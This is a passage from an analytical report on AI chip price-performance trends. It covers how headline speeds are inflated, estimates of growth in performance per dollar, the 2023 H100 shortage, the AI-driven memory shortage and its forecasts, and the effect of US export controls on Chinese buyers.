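Manufacturers may also base their headline figures on calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. Nvidia's Tensor Cores can double their speed by doing so, but only when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in a model are zero. The most prominent 4-bit figure on Nvidia's page for Rubin, 50 quadrillion operations per second, depends on skipping zeros. Without that, the figure is 35 quadrillion.

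Comparing chip speeds in different number formats can make progress look much faster than it was. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has presented a 1,000-fold gain between 2016 and 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that he compared 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on an old chip with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on a new one, with zero-skipping. Without zero-skipping, the new chip's figure is about 10,000 trillion. Going from 4 bits to 16 doubles the number size twice, and halving the speed each time would leave about 2,500 trillion. The like-for-like gain is therefore about 130-fold.

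The rule that halving the bits doubles the speed is only approximate. Rubin does 4 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits but 17.5 quadrillion at 8 bits, more than four times as many. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Someone whose work needs 16-bit numbers therefore gains less from these chips than someone who can use smaller formats. This source of improvement is also running out, because there is little or no room to shrink numbers below 4 bits, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

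### Growth of 49% a year since 2023

Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which means it doubles every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%, or a doubling every 2.3 to 1.4 years. The estimate covers 24 AI accelerators and weights each one by how much buyers spent on it:

**performance per dollar in a quarter = total performance of all chips sold ÷ total price of all chips sold**.

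Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the bits per number. The A100 scores the same at 16, 8 and 4 bits, because 312 × 16, 624 × 8 and 1,248 × 4 are equal. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half the size therefore doesn't raise a chip's score. The B300 does score higher at 4 bits, because its speed there is more than double its speed at 8 bits.

On this measure, an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. The table shows averages derived from Epoch AI's figures for each chip, with the H100 at its 2025 price set to 1. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100.

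| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| January to March 2024 | 0.94 | 0% |
| July to September 2024 | 1.03 | 0% |
| October to December 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| January to March 2025 | 1.60 | 47% |
| April to June 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| October to December 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The 49% annual growth figure is the slope of a line through all 12 quarters, so it depends heavily on when Blackwell arrived. From the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar grew about 2.5-fold in 2.75 years, or 40% a year.

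A longer comparison supports the higher figure. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has about 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times as high, a gain of 49% a year over nine years. The P100 had no Tensor Cores, so this includes a large gain from adding them, which chip designers cannot repeat.

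Epoch AI's method favours Google's and Amazon's chips, because it counts only what the two companies pay to have them made, while for Nvidia's chips it uses the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.9 on the table's scale and Amazon's Trainium2 scored 4.4, while Nvidia's GB300 scored 2.3. If an outside buyer had to pay twice Google's cost, the v6e's score would fall to 2.9. The effect on the overall average is small, because the v6e and Trainium2 made up only 5% of spending. Leaving them out lowers the final figure in the table by about 6%.

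The estimate would also miss most of a markup like the one in 2021, because Epoch AI gives almost every chip a single price for its whole time on the market. The exception is the H100 and its successor, the H200, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

### Earlier estimates

Earlier researchers reached quite different rates, partly because they measured different chips and formats, and partly because they used different prices.

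Asya Bergal's *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), published by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, is the most useful source for judging the effect of mining. It uses list prices as well as 38,138 street prices for 352 GPUs, the latter taken from a site that draws on Amazon, Newegg and eBay. Bergal attributes a 2017 rise in the cost of computing to cryptocurrency miners.

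In *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all the GPUs, and every 2.07 years among those that researchers had used in machine learning. They suspected that the gap arose partly because laboratories chose better GPUs over time. They use one price per GPU, do not specify whether it is a list price, and do not discuss mining.

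Epoch AI previously gave a growth rate of 37% a year. Its hardware database records each chip's price on release, so a later markup would not affect the result. Del Sozzo and colleagues also use release prices. They left out about a third of their GPUs because they could not find a price, and they warn that data-centre chips often have no official price because large buyers negotiate discounts.

| Estimate | What it measures | Price | Doubling time |
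|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 32-bit speed, 2007 to 2020 | List | 3.8 years |
| AI Impacts | 32-bit speed, 2011 to 2020 | Street | 5.1 years |
| AI Impacts | 16-bit multiply-and-add speed, 2015 to 2020 | Street | 1.4 years |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 32-bit speed, 2006 to 2021 | Not specified | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI's earlier rate | AI hardware | Release | 2.2 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit speed, Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007 to 2025 | Release | 2.0 years |
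| Epoch AI's current rate | Operations × bits, chips sold from 2023 to 2025 | Purchase | 1.7 years |

The choice of number format matters most. AI Impacts' own doubling times range from 1.4 to 5.1 years, mainly because Tensor Cores greatly increased 16-bit speed but did not affect the 32-bit speeds in its data. The figures therefore do not show that progress has steadily accelerated since 2020.

Mining had little effect on the long-run rate at which computing got cheaper. AI Impacts found that the cost of 32-bit computing, at street prices, fell tenfold in about 17 years. The data up to 2016 alone, before the mining boom, gave a figure of 16 years. The boom of 2017 and 2018 raised prices for a while, but by early 2020 the trend looked almost the same as before.

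### Computation per watt and the newest chips

Leading AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI, which means efficiency doubles about every two years. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) gives the same doubling time. Epoch AI's overview also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of only 29% a year. In one of its examples, Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020. That is a gain of 32% a year, between the other two rates.

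Rubin's efficiency again depends on the number format. Nvidia expects a 100 MW data centre to run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 watts each, including cooling and other equipment. That gives 1.6 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, or 7 trillion at 8 bits. Rahman puts the H100 at 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt for the chip alone. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so an H100 site would deliver about 0.7 trillion at 16 bits and 1.4 trillion at 8 bits. Efficiency therefore rose about 2.3-fold at 16 bits and fivefold at 8 bits in the four years between the two chips.

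New chips still draw more power than their predecessors because speed has grown faster than efficiency. Nvidia's top data-centre GPU was rated at 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025.

A shortage does not change a new chip's performance per watt. An RTX 3080 used as much electricity at $1,661 as it would have at $699. But high prices may lead a lab to keep using older, less efficient cards and so pay more for electricity to do the same work.

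The table compares the newest Nvidia GPU with two chips that Google announced in April 2026. Google designed the TPU 8t mainly for training and the TPU 8i mainly for running models.

| | Nvidia Rubin | Google TPU 8t | Google TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 4 bits, quadrillion operations per second | 35 | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| Memory | 288 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |

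Rubin is fast, but its value also depends on its price. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, report that Google's 8t chip offers up to 2.7 times the training performance per dollar of its previous chip, Ironwood. For running models, the 8i offers up to 1.8 times Ironwood's performance per dollar, and both new chips do up to twice as much work per watt. These are Google's own best-case figures. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still lists both chips as "coming soon" and Ironwood as generally available.

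Nvidia projects that generating text with one large model will cost a tenth as much on Rubin as on Blackwell. Rubin's advertised 4-bit speed is only 2.5 times that of the Blackwell B200, so most of this gain would have to come from other improvements, such as faster memory, links and software.

AMD has nearly caught up with Nvidia on some measures. Its MI355X, from 2025, is 12% faster than Nvidia's B300 in 16-bit calculations and has slightly more memory, but its power rating is 27% higher, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. They argue that Nvidia keeps its lead partly because its software is more efficient and more widely used.

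### A shortage in years of progress

A markup has the same effect on a buyer as moving back to a time when chips were less cost-effective. The size of the step back is

**years lost = doubling time × log₂(street price ÷ list price)**,

where log₂ gives the number of doublings. A price 2.38 times the list price is 1.25 doublings. If performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, the buyer loses 1.25 × 1.7 ≈ 2.1 years of progress. At Epoch AI's earlier rate, a doubling every 2.2 years, the loss is 2.75 years.

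The same calculation for other dates shows how quickly the RTX 3080 buyer's loss shrank. The summer 2021 figure uses StockX prices, and the others use eBay prices.

| Date | Street price ÷ list price | Years lost, doubling every 1.7 years | Years lost, doubling every 2.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May 2021 | 3.20 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Summer 2021 | 2.38 | 2.1 | 2.75 |
| December 2021 | 2.55 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
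| May 2022 | 1.29 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| August 2022 | 0.95 | None | None |

These figures are approximate because they apply a trend in AI accelerators to a gaming card. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's doubling time of 2.46 years for all GPUs may be a better match, and would make the summer 2021 loss about 3.1 years. The loss also varied by card. An RTX 3090 buyer paid 1.54 times the list price and lost 1.1 years at the faster accelerator rate.

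In 2022, performance per dollar recovered much faster than new chips could have improved it. Card prices fell 57% between January and early July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Graphics Card Prices Slid Another 14% in June, Down 57% Since January* (2022). That drop was equivalent to 1.2 doublings of performance per dollar, or about two years of normal progress.

The loss is temporary because a markup changes the price of chips at one moment without changing how fast they improve. Suppose a lab spends the same amount on chips every year and buys one unit of computing power in the first year. The table compares normal growth of 49% a year with a one-year shortage like that of 2021 and a permanent slowdown to 37% a year.

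| Year | Normal | One-year shortage | Permanent slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 3.31 | 3.31 | 2.57 |
| 5 | 4.93 | 4.93 | 3.52 |
| Total bought | 12.95 | 12.37 | 10.34 |

The shortage more than halves what the lab can buy in the first year, but after five years the lab's total is only 4% lower. The slowdown has little effect at first, but after five years it has cut the total by 20%, and the gap keeps growing.

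The lab never gets back the work it could not do in the first year. A student with a three-year grant might lose a third of the project to the shortage, and cheaper chips after the grant ended would not help. The calculation also assumes that the shortage ends. If another buyer permanently takes a large share of output, prices can stay above their earlier trend even though chips keep improving.

Mining does not seem to have slowed progress in chip design. Nvidia's flagship accelerator went from the P100 in 2016 to the H100 in 2022, a period that covers both mining booms. According to Epoch AI, the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, an improvement of 60% a year. Part of that improvement came from the introduction of Tensor Cores.

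### Efficiency and volume

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Better performance per dollar accounts for only part of this. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much as a year earlier, spending must also grow by

2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.7 times a year.

Epoch AI's spending figures roughly confirm this. Adjusted for inflation, spending on AI chips rose from about $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, growing by a factor of 1.76 a year. The match is not exact, because the two growth rates cover different periods and measure performance slightly differently.

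Buyers with fixed budgets therefore fall behind the industry even when there is no shortage. After three years at these rates, a university group that spends the same amount each year can buy 3.3 times as much computing power as before. The industry as a whole buys 15.6 times as much, so the group's share of new computing power falls by almost 80%.

A markup also matters less to a buyer whose budget is growing. A group with a fixed budget needs 2.1 years of chip improvements to make up for a price 2.38 times as high. A company whose purchases of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year would need about 11 months, as long as it could keep increasing its spending and find enough chips.

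That growth in spending may not last. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings to keep expanding at the same rate. If total spending on chips stopped growing, the computing power sold each quarter would grow by only 49% a year.

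Growth in volume may be slowing, but Epoch AI does not find the change statistically significant. The slowdown may just be a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

Peak speed can also understate how much useful work the chips can do. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure also accounts for memory and the links between chips, which often limit this kind of work.

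### What this means for forecasts

Forecasters often extend trends in chip prices to estimate when a given amount of computing will become affordable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that a leading system in 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. Small differences in the assumed growth rate have a large effect over several years. Suppose a system would cost $200 billion after five years of 49% annual growth in performance per dollar. At 36%, the lower end of Epoch AI's interval, the same computing power would cost about $315 billion. At 66%, the upper end, it would cost about $117 billion.

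The gap grows much wider over longer periods. In a well-known 2020 forecast of when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra assumed that computation per dollar would double about every 2.5 years around 2025. At that rate it would improve 16-fold in ten years, compared with 59-fold if it doubled every 1.7 years.

A shortage can distort the trend itself if a forecaster uses street prices over a short period. Suppose performance per dollar at list prices really doubles every 1.7 years, and the data end during a markup like that of summer 2021:

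| Length of the data | Doubling time if the data end in the shortage | Doubling time if the data start in the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 3.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 12 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |

With four years of data, the same technology can seem to improve three times as fast if the shortage comes at the start rather than the end. Release prices avoid this problem, but they do not show what buyers paid. A forecaster can use them to estimate how fast the technology improves, then add a separate estimate of the markup for the year in question.

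Even an undistorted trend may not continue, because some of its causes are running out. Dally attributes a 32-fold gain to smaller number formats. Without it, his 5,000-fold improvement would have been about 156-fold, or 52% a year instead of 103%. Epoch AI's 49% depends less on smaller formats because its measure excludes the ordinary doubling of speed when numbers shrink by half. But it includes gains beyond that doubling, such as the B300's at 4 bits, and chip designers cannot keep getting such gains from ever smaller formats.

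## Later shortages, in which AI is the buyer that crowds others out

AI companies have caused two shortages since mining on Ethereum ended. In 2023 they wanted more of Nvidia's H100 accelerators than Nvidia could deliver. Since 2025 their data centres have taken so much of the world's supply of memory chips that graphics cards, laptops and phones have become more expensive. The H100 shortage eased in about a year, but the memory shortage was still getting worse in late 2026.

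### The H100 shortage of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months cloud providers and start-ups were trying to buy the same chip. Pascal (2023), in *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, drew on conversations with cloud executives and AI founders to estimate how many H100s the main buyers wanted:

- 50,000 for OpenAI;
- 22,000 for Inflection, a start-up;
- 100,000 for Meta;
- 30,000 for each of four large cloud providers;
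- 100,000 for smaller clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda;
- 10,000 for each of four other AI companies.

These add up to 432,000 H100s, worth about $15 billion. Pascal called the numbers guesses and warned that some chips were counted twice, once for the cloud provider and once for its customer. The numbers still turned out to be low. Epoch AI's spending data imply that Nvidia sold about 56,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2023 and 420,000 in the fourth, when customers were still waiting for chips.

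Factories had the capacity to make more GPU chips. On the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the company had no problem making the chips themselves. Demand for almost everything except AI was weak, and TSMC expected its revenue to fall by about 10% that year. In 2021, by contrast, nearly every kind of chip had been scarce.

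The H100 was held up at a later step called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), in which TSMC mounts the GPU and its stacks of HBM side by side on a piece of silicon with very fine wiring. Orders for this step had suddenly tripled, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). TechSpot reported that TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company was trying to meet about 80% of these orders. AMD and other chip designers also needed this packaging. HBM was scarce too, and Pascal believed that SK Hynix supplied nearly all of the H100's HBM.

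TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity in 2024, but it was as wary of a temporary boom in AI as Nvidia had been of one in mining. Liu told analysts that nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" over AI into the long term. The company forecast that its revenue from AI processors for servers would grow by almost 50% a year. By Epoch AI's figures, spending on AI chips grew about sixfold between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024.

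### Waiting lists and rents

H100 buyers mostly had to wait, whereas during the mining boom anyone willing to pay a reseller could get a graphics card the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that the wait for a GPU server had reached 52 weeks. Nvidia raised prices only somewhat, and an H100 card sold for roughly $30,000 to $32,000.

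A delivery delay hurts the buyer even if the price stays the same, because newer chips offer more performance for the money by the time the order arrives. If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, paying the original price for a chip that arrives 11 months late is as poor value as paying 44% more for one delivered immediately. The buyer also loses the computing that the chip could have done during those 11 months.

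Nvidia decided which buyers got chips first. Pascal reports that Nvidia gave each cloud provider an allocation and wanted to know who the final users would be. A provider could get extra chips by bringing in a well-known company or a promising start-up as the user. Paying more up front also helped. Cloud executives suspected that Nvidia favoured providers that were not designing rival chips. Pascal also reports that CoreWeave, in which Nvidia had invested, had more H100s than Google's cloud service.

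The biggest buyers had the most success getting GPUs. Omdia estimated that Meta and Microsoft had each bought as many as 150,000 H100s, compared with 50,000 each for Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent. Server makers such as Dell and Lenovo could not get enough GPUs to fill their orders, which hurt the companies and universities that buy from them. The shortage had begun among cloud providers and then spread to AI companies of all sizes, according to *GPU Shortage Intensifies*.

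Some buyers made the shortage worse by reserving chips they did not yet need. One cloud executive told Pascal that scarcity made GPUs look like a lasting advantage over competitors, so companies hoarded them and the scarcity grew.

Analysts at the bank UBS found that the wait for an H100 fell in early 2024 from 8–11 months to 3–4 months, which Tom's Hardware saw as a sign that packaging capacity was growing. Cheah reports in *$2 H100s* that renting an H100 cost $8 an hour in 2023, if a customer could find one, and less than $2 on seven resale markets a year later. Willison (2024) summarises Cheah's three reasons for the fall: companies were reselling capacity they had reserved, many customers were adapting free models instead of training their own, and fewer start-ups were building large models from scratch.

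The fall in rental prices hurt anyone who had bought at the peak. Pascal puts a server with eight H100s at about $360,000, or $45,000 per GPU. A GPU rented out around the clock would earn back that price in 234 days at $8 an hour, or 938 days at $2, ignoring electricity and other running costs.

H100 rents have since recovered, although the chip is several years old. In October 2026 an index of transaction prices was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). SemiAnalysis explains that an H100 can still be the cheapest way to do some training work. It also found customers competing to pay $14 an hour for Nvidia's newer B200 on Amazon's short-notice market.

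### How HBM takes factory capacity from ordinary memory

Computers, phones and cars use DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) to hold the data they are working on. HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips, so manufacturers make it from the same wafers as ordinary memory. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make more than 90% of the world's DRAM.

HBM needs about three times the wafer area of ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, according to the chip-research firm TechInsights. The individual chips are larger, and some stacks fail during assembly or testing. Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers a month, and each wafer yields three units of ordinary memory or one unit of HBM:

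| Wafers used for HBM | HBM | Ordinary memory | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 | 10 | 270 | 280 |
| 20 | 20 | 240 | 260 |
| 40 | 40 | 180 | 220 |

Each unit of HBM displaces three units of ordinary memory. If the factory doubled its HBM output from 20 units to 40, it would need 20% more wafers to keep making the same amount of ordinary memory.

The amount of HBM in each AI chip is also growing. According to *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, a single Nvidia processor could carry 384 GB by 2027. If a gigabyte of HBM takes as much wafer area as three gigabytes of ordinary memory, the wafer area used for that HBM could instead provide 1,152 GB of ordinary memory, enough for 72 laptops with 16 GB each.

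AI servers use large amounts of ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. CSIS cites estimates that data centres will take between 50% and 70% of all memory chips made in 2026.

Memory makers entered this boom soon after a slump. In early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, says the companies are still wary of building too much and causing another collapse. A new memory plant costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to open, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

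### How contracts reserve the output

The largest buyers sign long-term agreements for memory that factories have not yet made. CSIS cites reports that in 2025 OpenAI secured up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month for its Stargate data centres, or about 40% of world output. OpenAI may use much less than this maximum. SK Hynix has reportedly sold its entire 2026 production. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

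Supply contracts shift a shortage onto the buyers who don't have them. Suppose buyers want 110 units of memory and factories make 100. If all buyers shared the shortfall equally, each would get about 9% less than they wanted. If contracts guarantee 60 units to the largest buyers, the others want 50 units and get only 40, a cut of 20%.

Smaller buyers have traditionally relied on short contracts and the spot market, where they pay the current price. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, calls this approach increasingly unworkable. Even a contract may not guarantee full delivery. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, said suppliers delivered less than his contracts called for, so the company had to buy the rest on the spot market. He put spot prices at 30% to 50% above contract prices.

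The contract price of a 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the standard memory for new PCs, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Each chip holds 2 GB, so the eight chips in a 16 GB laptop went from about $70 to $384.

### Graphics cards, servers and phones

Graphics cards use another type of DRAM, called GDDR, so the shortage affects them as well. TechSpot warned early on that the rise in DRAM prices could spread to GDDR. By November 2026 graphics card prices had soared because of the memory shortage, and Hively (2026) called the outlook gloomy in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*.

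Nvidia could also earn more by using scarce memory in AI accelerators than in graphics cards. IBTimes UK's *PC Gamers Warn of 2026 GPU Shortages* cites reports that Nvidia might make 30% to 40% fewer RTX 50 cards in early 2026 for this reason. These reports came from unnamed industry sources and described a plan, so they do not show how far production fell.

Cards with a lot of memory are especially vulnerable to shortages. Gizmodo found a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti on sale for $800, while one manufacturer, Zotac, had only 8 GB cards listed on Amazon. Small manufacturers suffer most because they buy too little memory to negotiate good terms. The scarcity of high-memory cards is bad for students who want to run AI models at home, because an 8 GB card can hold at most four billion parameters in 16-bit format.

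By September 2026 the RTX 5090 cost 2.5 times its launch price, a slightly larger markup than the RTX 3080's in summer 2021. The memory shortage explains only part of the increase, because AI buyers were also bidding for the card itself.

*AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that manufacturers were raising server prices months after customers had signed contracts, and that the cost of some memory-heavy machines had tripled. Financial firms paid the higher prices because the computing was worth it to them. A university with a fixed grant would have to accept 31% less hardware after a 45% price rise.

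Companies that make consumer products have passed much of the cost on to buyers. DRAM can account for up to 30% of the cost of making a phone or laptop. Before the start of 2026, Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15% to 20%. Apple raised the starting price of the iPhone 18 Pro models by $100 and reportedly cut its orders for their components. IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026, according to Herbst. Car makers have a further problem because they must test a new supplier's parts for a long time before using them.

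CSIS expects large AI companies to keep their access to computing because they can pay high prices and have multi-year contracts. It expects smaller companies, universities and even some governments to have less access. Mining in 2021 barely affected the large AI laboratories, which are now among the buyers driving up the price of computing.

### Nvidia's $100 billion supply gap

Nvidia is short of memory too, even though it has close relationships with all three suppliers. In August 2026 it told analysts it expected revenue to grow about 70% the following year. Customers' forecasts implied that revenue could double, but suppliers could not make enough parts. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, calculates that the gap would leave more than $100 billion of demand unmet.

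The calculation starts from analysts' average estimate of $411 billion in revenue for Nvidia's current financial year:

- doubling would give $822 billion;
- growth of 70% would give $699 billion;
- the gap is $123 billion, or 15% of what customers say they want.

This covers whole AI systems, including central processors and networking chips, so it does not show how many GPUs are missing. It also depends on forecasts, not firm orders. Customers who fear a shortage have a reason to ask for too much, as companies in Nvidia's supply chain did before the 2018 glut. Nvidia also benefits if investors believe demand is almost unlimited.

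However, some companies that install Nvidia systems told Martin that customers waited as long as a year. Waits differ widely between suppliers. Dell and other manufacturers quoted one salesman 12 to 16 weeks, but he could get some machines from Supermicro in about two weeks because it had taken the risk of stocking them in advance.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, named memory as the biggest constraint and said its price would rise further in 2027. She added that AI construction was causing much of the shortage, so expensive memory was a sign of strong demand for Nvidia's products. Phone makers face the same price rise without the gain in sales.

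### A shortage until 2030 or a glut by 2028

Forecasts for the memory market differ by several years:

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Shortage lasts until 2030 |
| Gerry Chen of Team Group | Worst period ends in mid-2027; balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest |
| Intel's chief executive | No relief until 2028 |
| Industry forecasts cited by CSIS | Shortage could last at least through 2027 |
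| DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication | Shortage could become a glut by 2028 |

The main argument for a long shortage is that factories expand slowly. Dan Kim, TechInsights' chief strategy officer, told a seminar in September 2026 that a new plant takes more than three years (박, 2026, *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다"*). Kim also argued that AI companies had begun to make money, so their demand would not fade as earlier booms had. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider® AI semiconductors HBM Memory market* adds that the market is becoming less prone to booms and slumps because most HBM is not a commodity. A memory maker cannot easily sell one customer's HBM to another, so it has less reason to build up stock without an order.

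History supports the opposite case. Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, expects new plants to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and warns that every earlier memory boom ended when new supply arrived. High prices have already led to a lot of construction. Counterpoint Research expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, and has moved its timetable forward by more than six months. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that memory companies' shares had stopped rising by July 2026 as investors considered the risk of a glut. In September, *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raised the prospect of overcapacity.

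Whether 50% more capacity is enough depends on how fast demand for HBM grows. Return to the factory with 100 wafers, and suppose that 20 of them are for HBM. After the expansion it has 150:

| Growth in HBM demand over two years | Wafers for HBM | Wafers for ordinary memory | Change in ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 130 | +63% |
| 2 times | 40 | 110 | +38% |
| 3.1 times | 62 | 88 | +10% |
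| 5 times | 100 | 50 | −38% |

Spending on AI chips grew 1.76-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, a rate equivalent to 3.1-fold growth over two years. If demand for HBM grew at that rate, ordinary memory would become slightly more plentiful. If it grew faster, the shortage could continue even after the new plants open, and if AI spending stalled, there would be far too much memory on the market. The 20% share is only an assumption, but the calculation shows how a moderate disagreement about AI spending can lead one forecaster to expect a shortage and another a glut.

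Many of the most pessimistic forecasts come from companies that sell memory. Team Group's gross margin rose to 49.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and predictions of scarcity encourage its customers to buy now. But memory makers have reason to be cautious about building new plants, because they would bear the losses in a glut. Orders are an unreliable guide to demand. Counterpoint Research warns that some customers may be ordering the same memory twice, and CIGI describes hoarding by businesses ranging from street traders to major manufacturers.

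The shortage seems likely to last until at least late 2027, because few new plants can reach full production before then. Forecasts for 2029 or 2030 are much less reliable, since they depend on AI spending several years ahead.

### Export controls as a shock made by policy

A government can also create a supply shock without any change in demand or output. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within limits that ruled out the H100. Epoch AI estimates that in early 2025 the H20 offered about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. If performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, this set Chinese buyers back about 2.7 years. Compared with Nvidia's GB200, which customers elsewhere were already buying, they were about 4.1 years behind.

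Epoch AI measures peak arithmetic speed, so these figures exaggerate the H20's weakness for some work. The chip has more memory bandwidth than the H100, which helps when generating text with a language model.

Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers anyway. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it, and spending on the chip fell from $4.4 billion in the first quarter to $1.9 billion in the second and $0.2 billion in the third. Epoch AI records none in the fourth. The US government agreed to grant licences that summer, but by then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip, which also contributed to the collapse in sales.

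The US government changed course in December 2025, when it announced that Nvidia could sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers and pay the government 25% of the revenue. But Herbst wrote in November 2026 that inquiries involving Nvidia's chief executive might lead Washington to restrict chip sales to China further, and that Korean memory makers could then face stricter checks on who uses their products.

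Controls of this kind can help buyers elsewhere, because Nvidia can use the HBM and packaging capacity it no longer needs for Chinese orders to make chips for other customers. The H20 accounted for about a tenth of world spending on AI chips in early 2025, so the potential benefit was noticeable but limited.

Restrictions on Chinese memory companies make the shortage worse for American buyers. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. Kim estimated that it had about 30% of the Chinese market but almost none of the North American one. The Pentagon lists both CXMT and YMTC, which makes storage chips, as linked to China's military, and other US rules restrict dealings with them. Apple has argued for permission to use Chinese memory in consumer products. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which would lose sales and pricing power if Apple got permission, oppose this and warn that intervention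 could distort the market.

Chinese memory could relieve part of the shortage, because CXMT is expected to expand mainly in ordinary DRAM, the kind that phone and laptop makers lack. CSIS suggests that companies could limit the security risks by putting Chinese chips only in products sold in China, which would free memory from other suppliers for products sold elsewhere.

### The four shocks compared

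The table sets the two AI shortages and the H20's collapse beside the mining boom.

| | Mining, 2020 to 2022 | H100, 2023 to 2024 | Memory, since 2025 | H20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who caused it | Ethereum miners, together with people at home | AI companies and cloud providers | AI data centres | US and Chinese governments |
| What ran short | Graphics cards and their parts | Advanced packaging and HBM | Factory capacity for DRAM | Nothing; rules stopped the sales |
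| Who lost access | Gamers, students and small laboratories | Start-ups, small clouds and server makers' customers | Device makers, universities and small companies | Chinese AI companies |
| How prices moved | RTX 3080 reached 3.2 times its list price | Rents were $8 an hour, then fell below $2 | A DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 to $48 | A third of the H100's performance per dollar, then no sales |
| What ended it | Cheaper ether, the approaching Merge and weaker PC demand | More packaging capacity and resold reservations | Still under way | No recovery in H20 sales by the end of 2025 |

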